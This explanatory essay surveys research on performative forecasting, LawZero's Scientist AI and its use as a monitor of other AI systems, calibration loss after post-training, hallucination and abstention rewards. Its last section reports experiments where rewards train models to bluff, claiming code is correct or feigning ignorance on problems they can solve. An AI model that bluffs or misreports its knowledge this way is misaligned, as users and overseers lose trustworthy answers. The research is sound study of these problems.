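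Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability q that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and that reading the forecast makes the true probability p = 0.1 + 0.8q. The forecast is accurate only if q = 0.1 + 0.8q, which gives q = 0.5. The expected Brier penalty is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p) = 0.25 − 0.6(q − 0.5)².

| Published forecast q | Resulting probability p | Error (q − p)² | Unpredictability p(1 − p) | Expected penalty |
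|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The only accurate forecast, 0.5, gets the worst expected Brier score. Forecasts of 0 and 1 score best because, although slightly wrong, they make the event much easier to predict. The Brier score is proper only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. The logarithmic score has the same problem, although it penalises misplaced certainty too heavily for 0 or 1 to be best. Forecasts of about 0.04 or 0.96 have an expected penalty of 0.46, compared with 0.69 for the accurate forecast.

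Fornasiere and colleagues note that several fields discovered this phenomenon independently. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. In machine learning, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020. They distinguish a *stable* forecast, which is best given the outcomes it produces, from an *optimal* one, which has the lowest penalty after accounting for its influence on outcomes. Here the stable forecast is 0.5 and the optimal ones are 0 and 1.

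How training treats p determines which of these it favours. If the training program holds p fixed when it adjusts the forecast q, the slope of the penalty is 2(q − p) = 0.4(q − 0.5), and each small adjustment moves q towards 0.5. If the program also accounts for how q changes p, the slope is −1.2(q − 0.5), and each small adjustment moves q away from 0.5. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that no training signal pass back through a published forecast.

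Their remedy also changes the question from how probable a bank run is to how probable it would be *if the system published q*, for many values of q. The questioner supplies q, so the estimator cannot improve its score by choosing it. In the example, a good estimator would answer 0.1 for q = 0, 0.5 for q = 0.5 and 0.9 for q = 1. A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for a value of q that equals the estimator's answer, in this case 0.5, and publishes it.

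Sometimes there are several such values. If depositors panic only when the forecast is at least 0.5, the probability of a run might be 0.05 below that threshold and 0.95 above it. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 would then both be accurate, so accuracy alone would not determine which one to give. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the forecast that commits least about the future. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to choose the safer forecast by a rule that people have inspected. That seems sensible for a bank, but it means that the system as a whole chooses a forecast for its effects.

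When people react to a forecast, there may be no accurate forecast to publish. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the forecast probability of a traffic jam is at least 0.5. The probability of a jam might then be 0.1 if they avoid the road and 0.9 if they don't, so any published forecast will be wrong by at least 0.4. This can happen only if the probability of the event jumps as the forecast changes, since a probability that varies continuously with the forecast must equal it somewhere. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold publish the forecast with the smallest error or publish nothing.

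Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these "what if we published q" questions is an open problem. Past data can mislead, because forecasters tend to publish high probabilities when an event is already likely, which makes their forecasts look more influential than they are. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small cases in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear how well lessons from such cases would carry over to elections or financial markets.

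Customers' choices could also bring the problem back after training. If customers try ten forecasting systems and keep the one with the best record, they will favour systems that publish extreme forecasts in cases like the bank's. Consequence invariance stops developers from choosing a version this way, but it does not apply to their customers.

The case is harder when publishing almost any forecast makes it true. Bengio and colleagues imagine a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. If a forecaster publishes a probability between ¼ and ¾ that the marker will move right, that becomes the real probability. The forecaster could then be accurate at every step and still steer the marker towards position 5, by giving "right" a high probability when the marker is below 5 and a low one when it is above.

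To exclude this, they define consequence invariance mathematically, requiring that futures the starting probabilities treat as mirror images be interchangeable. An invariant forecaster that gives "right" a probability of 0.7 at position −3 must give "left" a probability of 0.7 at position 3. It therefore cannot steer towards 5 from both sides, but it can still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The requirement applies to the training process, not to every imperfect estimator it produces. They leave open how much protection it gives in practice, which depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

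### Whether training could still produce goals

An estimator trained only for accuracy might still acquire goals, much as natural selection, which favors leaving offspring, produced animals that pursue food. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a network with random parameters is very unlikely to have coherent goals, and that the ideal estimator has none. The danger is that training might produce a network with goals on the way from the random network to the ideal estimator.

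Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on this risk. They call an estimator dangerous if releasing its answers, with a safety check in place, would raise the chance of some specified harm above a set limit. The probability that training has produced a dangerous estimator, at any step, is at most

C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous estimators among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. The proof takes a few lines, so the argument depends mainly on whether R and C are small.

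To show why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine an estimator that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved messages per user, or 10,000 errors in all. If one estimator in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

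However, errors in neural networks often have a common cause. An estimator that underrates slow emotional harm could approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and the share of such estimators might be closer to one in a hundred than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The beliefs implanted in Slocum and colleagues' experiments affected many tasks, which suggests that one mistake can produce a coordinated pattern of errors without any goal behind it.

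LawZero argues that C should be small because training never rewards harm. But dangerous estimators might happen to share some feature that training favours. Nobody can yet calculate C or R. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many such networks, but it could not prove the claim by finding none. They also concede that an estimator could have internal beliefs it never puts into words, which would be a problem for any attempt to train honesty.

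### How the choice of data and questions matters

People must choose which records to collect, which questions to ask in training and which outcomes count as harmful. These choices reflect preferences, but not all of them bias the answers. Doubling the weight of a whole question leaves the best answer to it unchanged, as the rain example showed. If the estimator has limited capacity, the extra weight makes it more accurate on that question and perhaps less accurate on others. Bengio and colleagues use this effect by requiring that training give enough weight to questions about harm.

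Choosing which records to train on is riskier because it can bias the answers in one direction. If journals publish only the successful trials of a drug, an estimator trained on them will overestimate how well the drug works, unless it learns that the failures are missing. The formal model treats the selection of each record as something to explain, so the estimator could in principle correct for this, but it needs some evidence of what was left out, such as registered trials with no published results. The safety argument also assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the system.

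Fornasiere and colleagues accept that human science reflects human interests, and do not want to change that. They argue for a disinterested machine because it isn't yet clear that AI systems can handle the responsibility that comes with having interests.

### How useful a pure predictor would be

The Scientist AI would not run experiments on its own initiative. If two theories fit all the data equally well, it would not settle on either, and a person or another program would have to choose a test to distinguish them. LawZero wants to put such choices in separate code that people can inspect. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the safety argument does not cover larger agents built around the estimator, although LawZero is working on them.

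The system would also refuse to answer some questions. LawZero imagines a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The estimator puts the chance that they would work at 55%, and the chance that releasing this number would lead to harm at 30%. The scaffold compares that risk with the risk of releasing nothing, and withholds the answer. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio described this as a system that may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The user may still infer from a refusal that the steps are worth trying.

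Bengio and colleagues argue that the estimator could in principle do everything a text predictor can, because it could estimate the probability of each possible next word. They have not shown that training can achieve this at a similar cost. They also do not plan to start from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to train a competitive system from scratch while commercial models keep improving.

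This matters most for LawZero's plan to use the estimator to monitor other AI systems. An estimator that understands much less than the system it monitors might be honest and still assign nearly the same risk to safe and dangerous plans, like the forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day.

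## How text prediction and answer rewards affect calibration

Text prediction already trains a learner on accuracy alone in a narrow sense, because its loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. But the loss scores the probability of each next token, while someone asking a question wants to know how likely the whole answer is to be right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, and that training on rewards often undoes this calibration.

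### Confidence in a meaning

A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Its probability is divided among these strings, so the probability of any one of them is a poor measure of its confidence in Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning, and take the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", its confidence is 70%. The model is calibrated over meanings if its confidence matches how often the largest group is right, so that among questions where its confidence is 70%, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

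This definition concerns how often a model gives an answer when asked the same question many times, not the confidence it states. A model could be calibrated in this sense and still add "I'm certain" to every answer. The definition also covers only the most frequent answer, so a model that answers "Paris" the right share of the time, say 70%, could still divide the other 30% badly between "Rome" and "Berlin".

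### Why a miscalibrated model leaves an easy reduction in loss

Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. A crude correction would lower its loss. Whenever its confidence is 70%, it could multiply the probability of every string in the favourite group by 6/7 and the probability of every other string by 4/3, which brings its confidence down to 60%. The relative probabilities of different wordings within each group stay the same, so the loss changes only through the split between the favourite group and the rest. The average loss from that split is

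−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696 before the correction, and

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673 after it.

The correction requires no new knowledge of geography. If training continues until no such correction helps, the model must be calibrated. Only one of the argument's three steps has a complete proof.

- *A model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss.* Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for every model, every set of questions and every way of grouping answers. They also prove an approximate version, which implies that a model whose confidence is off by 0.1 could reduce its loss by at least 0.02. In the example, the reduction is 0.023.
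- *Base models have already made every correction that is easy to learn.* This is an assumption. A theorem by Błasiok and colleagues supports something similar: the lowest-loss network in a large enough family leaves no useful correction that a slightly smaller network could represent. It does not show that ordinary training finds that network.
- *The correction is easy to learn if the model can predict what it is going to answer.* A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely it has to adjust its first word, before there is any answer to adjust. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment is simple to compute from g, the chance that an answer beginning with a given word will end up in the favourite group. In the example, the model multiplies the word's probability by 1 − 0.36g and then rescales. They do not prove that training would discover this.

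The model only has to predict its own answer, which may be wrong. This should be easy when it replies directly but much harder when it first works through a mathematics problem, because it usually can't predict its answer until it has finished. The argument also gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards, since the equivalence in the first step requires a proper score.

### Tests on base and post-trained models

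Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: school mathematics, competition mathematics, trivia, and factual questions that developers had selected for difficulty. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning.

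Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Calibration error in these tests is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, without squaring. Qwen3-8B had the following calibration error on competition mathematics.

| | Word or phrase | Sentence | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Post-trained model | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |

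An error of 0.947 is only possible if the model is almost always sure and almost always wrong. Few models could solve such problems without writing out their reasoning, but the base model gave varied wrong answers, while the post-trained model kept repeating the same one. This figure may exaggerate the problem, because Qwen models often reasoned at length even when told not to. Nakkiran and colleagues discarded those responses, so the remaining ones may not be typical. Still, many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

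Base models are *under*confident when they reason step by step, which accounts for the base model's error of 0.203. On school mathematics, their most common final answer is nearly always right, but it may make up only a modest share of the 50 samples.

A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that changing the training objective harms calibration more than switching from web text to conversation, though one family of models is limited evidence. The first version was the base model. The second came from training to imitate example conversations, which uses the same logarithmic score as pretraining. The third came from further training with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of answers people prefer relative to answers they reject, and is not a proper score. Only the third was badly miscalibrated.

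Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the idea that the model has to predict its own answer. They trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to immediately predict the model's eventual answer. Calibration was worse where the add-on predicted poorly, which included every case of step-by-step reasoning and the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

More accurate base models were not better calibrated. A model with half a billion parameters gets far more questions wrong than a large one, but its sampled answers also vary more.

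The argument only covers questions that resemble the training text. A base model matches the frequency of answers in text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised to find base models miscalibrated on a test of common misconceptions, where many writers are confidently wrong.

### Why a calibrated base model still makes errors

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a well-fitted base model must produce such errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. The proof compares generating text with the simpler task of telling valid statements from errors.

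Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible errors. A test for classifiers consists half of strings from the training distribution and half of errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a string as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If r is the share of the test that this classifier gets wrong, then the model's own error rate when it generates text is at least

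2r − |V|/|E| − δ.

Suppose the classifier accepts a fraction x of the errors. The model gives each of these errors a probability above 1/|E|, so they make up at least a fraction x of its output. Suppose the classifier also rejects a fraction y of the true text, because the model gives those strings a probability of 1/|E| or less. If the model is calibrated in a minimal sense, it generates such low-probability strings about as often as they occur in the training text, and δ is the size of any mismatch. The valid strings among them make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest must be errors. Adding the two groups of errors gives an error rate of at least x + y − |V|/|E| − δ. Since the test is half true text and half errors, r is (x + y)/2, which gives the bound.

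Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues give. If the model produced its high-probability strings too often, it could lower its loss by scaling down all their probabilities.

Birthdays are a practical example of the bound. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and no pattern from which a model could work out the birthday of someone it has never read about. A method due to Alan Turing can estimate how often a model will be asked about such people. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday does not appear in the training text at all. We should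 therefore expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

For N training statements, of which a share s are about people whose birthday appears once, the theorem says that with a probability of at least 99% the error rate is at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

When s = 0.2, the bound is 0.18 − δ for 100 million statements and 0.08 − δ for one million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about s, so the bound is nearly the best possible when N is large.

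The theorem assumes that the facts have no pattern and that people ask about them as often as they occur in the training text. It therefore has little bearing on Einstein's birthday, which appears many times, or on spelling, which has patterns a model can learn. Models can also get learnable things wrong if their design is too limited. A model that predicts each word from only the two before it cannot use a "She" or "He" at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" later on, so it will be wrong at least half the time if both beginnings are equally common.

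A calibrated model can still make errors. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it should give each date a probability of about 1/365, and over many such people its guesses will be right about that often. But the model samples one date and states it as fact, as in "Her birthday is 3 July". A user who sees only that reply can't tell that the next one would name a different date.

The bound implies that a model that never errs must have a large δ, and so be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Such a model is easy to build, and Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers some questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Hallucination is therefore inevitable only for well-fitted base models, and post-training could in principle remove most of it by teaching them to abstain.

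### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Whether post-training teaches a model to say "I don't know" depends on how that answer is scored. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it lower than an answer containing a falsehood.

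The same grading also affects how often a learner repeats the answer it considers most likely. Suppose it gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3. If it samples answers in these proportions, it will be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always answers A, it will be right 70% of the time. Under text prediction, the frequency of an answer is a forecast, but a reward for correctness pushes the learner towards always choosing A. Fifty samples would then suggest 100% confidence, even if the learner still gives A a probability of only 0.7.

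Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the result as redistributing probability among outputs the base model could already produce. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(expected reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, the share of answer A rises from 70% to 78% if β is 1, and to over 99% if β is 0.1.

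Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and giving 0 for "I don't know". A learner that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t. A penalty of 3 therefore sets the bar at 75%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (bar 50%) | Penalty 3 (bar 75%) | Penalty 9 (bar 90%) |
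|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold for answering to be written into each question. A single model can then score best at every threshold by answering only when it is confident enough. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers readily scores best when penalties are mild, while a more cautious one scores best when they are severe.

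Grading at one bar only gives a learner reason to know which side of it each answer falls on. Grading at many bars does more. Multiply the scores by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, and suppose the grader picks t at random between 0 and 1. If the learner answers whenever t is below some number r, its average score is cr − r²/2, where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This equals half of

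c − (c − r)²,

which is a reward for correctness minus the Brier penalty for stating a confidence of r. A learner that has to decide when to abstain at every possible bar therefore has the same incentives as one that is paid for correct answers and honest probabilities.

### Experiments with rewards for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −1, and "I don't know" scored a fixed amount a, which they varied. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. They reported the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

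| Reward for "I don't know" | Bar for answering | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Each question had four options besides "I don't know", so a blind guess was right 25% of the time. Abstaining for a reward of −0.5 could therefore never score better than guessing, and neither model abstained at that reward. Granite got 47% of questions right before training. When the reward for abstaining was high enough that answering needed more than 47% accuracy to match it, refusing every question scored better than answering every question. A model that could barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would then score best by refusing nearly every question, which is roughly what Granite did.

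Qwen was more selective. Before training, it answered 67.5% of questions right and 32.5% wrong. After training at a reward of 0.3, it answered 48% right and 10.3% wrong. This meant 82% of the answers it still gave were right, but it lost almost as many right answers as wrong ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points are meaningless.

On open-ended mathematics problems, the rewards alone did not teach Granite to abstain. Before training, it said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases, and training cannot reinforce a response that the model never tries. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After further training with rewards, its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and its right answers from 46% to 35%. It did worse when the examples said "I don't know" only for questions it had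 got wrong. Jha and colleagues think this happened because there were twice as many "I don't know" examples, and the model never recovered.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, told Qwen3-14B the confidence bar for answering each question, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, and rewarded it accordingly. Four variants of this training produced no consistent improvement, though each run used only 504 questions. They then kept the model's answers unchanged and trained a separate selector, a modified copy of the model that judges whether a proposed answer is correct. They compared it with a filter based on the original model's confidence, rescaled to fit a set of trivia questions. With bars of 65% and 85%, the selector let through answers to 30.9% of new trivia questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The filter let through answers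 to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong.

On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector still beat the filter but scored worse than a system that never answers. This means it was too confident on this new kind of question. A learner can get better at judging its answers in one field and still answer when it should abstain in another.

### Why a reward for calibration can leave accuracy unchanged

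Developers can also ask a model to state its confidence and reward it with a scoring rule. In 2025 Damani and colleagues proposed a method called RLCR, in which the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A model that is right with probability p and says so can expect

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This expected reward increases with p, so the model has reason to be both honest and accurate. Without the term for correctness, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1 and lowest when p is one half. Improving from 30% accuracy to 50% would lower it from −0.21 to −0.25. A model that always answered wrongly and stated 0% confidence would get a perfect score.

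Even the combined reward gives a weaker incentive to be right on hard questions than plain right-or-wrong grading. Its slope is 2p, which is below plain grading's slope of 1 whenever p is below one half. This might be one reason such rewards sometimes reduce accuracy.

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) observed that a model trained with RLCR stated different confidences for answers that meant the same thing, so they reward agreement among sampled answers instead. The model produces eight answers to each question. A right answer is rewarded with the fraction of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong answer with the fraction that disagree. If the model is calibrated in the intended way, its right answers agree with each other and its wrong answers vary.

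Yu and colleagues prove that the agreement reward alone gives no direct incentive to be right. Eight different wrong answers each receive the full reward of 1, as do eight identical right answers. Replacing one of the wrong answers with a right one would lower the average to 0.875, because no other answer agrees with it. With four right answers and four different wrong ones, the average is only 0.71. A model that starts with mostly wrong answers would therefore see its reward fall before greater accuracy raised it. Yu and colleagues therefore add a reward for correctness and give the agreement reward more weight only later in training, when right answers are more common.

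Three models were trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested on that dataset and three others. The table gives average accuracy and then average calibration error over the four datasets. Rewarding Doubt is another method that scores stated confidence.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42%, 0.17 | 33%, 0.26 | 43%, 0.20 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 45%, 0.19 | 34%, 0.26 | 44%, 0.21 |
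| Rewarding Doubt | 39%, 0.20 | 33%, 0.12 | 29%, 0.13 |
| RLCR | 41%, 0.16 | 36%, 0.20 | 41%, 0.18 |
| Correctness and agreement | 43%, 0.11 | 33%, 0.11 | 44%, 0.13 |

Adding the agreement reward reduced calibration error in all three models with little or no loss of accuracy. Rewarding Doubt also made Mistral much better calibrated, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because calibration error is based on stated confidence for Rewarding Doubt and RLCR, and on agreement among samples for the other methods.

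In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the right-or-wrong reward raised calibration error by at most 0.013. This is a small increase, although they present their method as a remedy for the damage that such rewards do to calibration. The damage may be larger with longer training, or when developers start from a base model that is still well calibrated.

### Wrong answers in the models of late 2026

Commercial models have improved greatly since most of these experiments. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining scores 0 and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The best models at launch scored only slightly above 0. A year later, GPT-6 Astra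 reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 43, according to Artificial Analysis, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 67.

Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly, which implies that they got about 24% and 12% wrong, respectively, and that each declined about 9%. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing more answers. Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right, and Fable 5.2 to a little under three fifths, so even a leading model guesses more often than it abstains when it doesn't know the answer.

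The share of unknown questions that a model answers wrongly is a poor measure on its own. Before the newest models came out, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience, 1%, presumably because it declined almost everything it did not know. The test also measures abstention at a single threshold and doesn't measure how confident a model is in its answers, so it can't show whether answers Fable 5.2 gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

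### Whether post-training damages the belief or its expression

When a post-trained model is overconfident, it may have lost information about which of its answers are likely to be right, or it may have kept that information but stopped acting on it. The learner that always answers A shows that a learner can produce overconfident samples even when its belief is good.

An overconfident model may still rank its answers correctly by how likely they are to be right. Suppose it reports 95% confidence on answers that are right 75% of the time. Temperature scaling, a common repair that *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tries to improve on, raises all the odds to the same power. A power of 0.37 turns 95% into 75% and 99% into 85%. If a single power restores calibration on new questions, the model's confidence was on the wrong scale but still ranked the answers correctly.

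Yu and colleagues measured ranking as the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Right-or-wrong rewards barely changed it, moving Llama from 0.75 to 0.77, Qwen from 0.79 to 0.78 and Mistral from 0.74 to 0.75. This suggests that the rewards did not destroy much information. But the Llama model, at least, had already been through instruction tuning, and the experiment does not show what that earlier stage did. Poor ranking would not prove that information was missing either, because a model that repeats its answer all 50 times it is asked a question, and does so for every question, shows 100% confidence throughout, whatever it believes.

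*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from inside models. It tested ten instruction-tuned models on answerable and unanswerable questions and, just before the first word of each reply, compared the model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain. The difference distinguished the two sorts of question far better than chance (0.81 on the same ranking scale), yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Parts of the network that favour abstaining tended to act in later layers than parts that favour answering, and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier based on these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12 percentage points more often than the models did.

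These models evidently had information they did not use. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not test the corresponding base models, so post-training may not be the cause. Recognising that a question has no answer also differs from knowing that one's answer has a 70% chance of being right.

A model's confidence also depends on how the conversation is set up. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user supplies it. Since the answer is the same in both cases, at least part of the overconfidence seems to depend on whether the answer is attributed to the model or the user.

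A more decisive experiment would follow one model from pretraining through each stage of post-training. Every version would judge the same list of questions with proposed answers, because otherwise a change in what the model answers could be mistaken for a change in what it knows. The experimenters would train the same kind of probe on each version to predict which proposed answers are correct, and test it on subjects it was not trained on. They would also record each version's stated confidence and its choices among bets, which Smolin and Wilder used to infer beliefs from behaviour. *CALIBER* (2026) is a suitable starting point because it trains models from the same checkpoint, either with correctness rewards alone or with squared-error rewards for confidence stated both before and after reasoning.

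If the probe worked equally well on every version while stated confidence became less accurate, post-training would have damaged only the expression of the belief. If the probe also got worse, that would be evidence of damage to the belief itself, or at least to the form in which the model stores it. A probe with many training examples might learn to judge the answers itself instead of reading the model's judgement. Terven and colleagues controlled for this with a method that fits the same labels but can only rescale the model's existing confidence. The experimenters would also need to alter the internal signal and check that the model's answers changed, because a signal that the model never uses would not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for a belief.

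## Whether training can make a model say what it believes

A learner with accurate beliefs may still get more reward by reporting something it doesn't believe. A reward can depend only on what somebody can check, and a true report may be harder to check than a false one. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) work out when such a reward teaches a model to bluff.

### When bluffing earns more than trying

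In one task, a model has to say whether a Python function has a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, which is an input on which the function fails. A program then runs the function on that input to check. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because passing them doesn't prove that a function has no bugs. The model therefore gets a fixed reward b for answering "correct", whether or not the function works. For answering "buggy", it gets r if the function fails on the counterexample and 0 if it doesn't.

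On a function that has a bug, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An attempt to demonstrate the bug earns r with probability p, the model's success rate, so it is worth pr on average. Trying pays better than bluffing when

pr/b > 1.

The training method applies this comparison to groups of eight answers to the same prompt. It makes an answer more likely if it earned more than the group's average. One of the models, a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters, starts with p = 0.735, and b is 0.3. If r is 0.51, an attempt is worth 0.375 and a bluff is worth 0.3. In a group of four attempts and four bluffs, the expected average is about 0.34, so training favours the attempts. If r is 0.388, an attempt is worth 0.285 and training favours the bluffs. Attempts and bluffs are worth the same when r is about 0.41.

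The model's belief about the function does not appear in this comparison. If only two in five of its counterexamples work, a model that is certain there is a bug still earns more by bluffing whenever r is below 2.5b.

A second task uses simple logic. The model receives some facts, some rules such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and a goal, and must answer whether the goal follows. To show that it doesn't, the model must list everything that does follow. Bottman and Oblomkov give a reward of 0.6 for answering "it follows" without a proof, so that this answer is the equivalent of "correct".

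The third task is school arithmetic, where a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and "I don't know" earns 0. The model bluffs here by claiming not to know something it could have worked out. Adding λ to every score gives the same comparison as before, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The model gets 70.1% of its answers right, so the threshold is a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of new problems, including every one that it had solved eight times out of eight before training. (In Jha and colleagues' experiment with rewards for abstaining, pr/b works out at 0.72 for the setting in which Granite refused every question.)

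Bottman and Oblomkov define "honesty" as the share of buggy functions, or of goals that don't follow, that the model judges correctly. In arithmetic, it is the share of problems that the model answers. A run *collapses* if this share ends at 20% or less and *survives* if it ends at 60% or more. The table gives the values of pr/b that are closest to the threshold among those where every run had the same outcome, with p measured before training.

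| Task | p | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Arithmetic | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Most of these figures come from one or two runs, and the range for code is wide, but comparing pr with b predicts the outcomes fairly well without any fitted constant.

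### Why the threshold moves during training

Training on one function also changes the model's answers about others. On functions that work, "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it there makes the model more likely to say "correct" everywhere. To a first approximation, a step of training makes "buggy" more likely on functions with bugs exactly when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W₀c)/(W₁b).

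A function that the model calls "buggy" with probability h has weight h(1 − h), which is highest when the model is undecided and 0 when it always gives the same answer. W₁ is the total weight of the buggy functions, W₀ is the total weight of the working ones, and p̃ is the success rate calculated with these weights. The model loses c when it calls a working function buggy, and in the code task c equals b. The term s compares how strongly the verdict on a buggy function shifts when the model trains on a working function with how strongly it shifts when the model trains on another buggy one.

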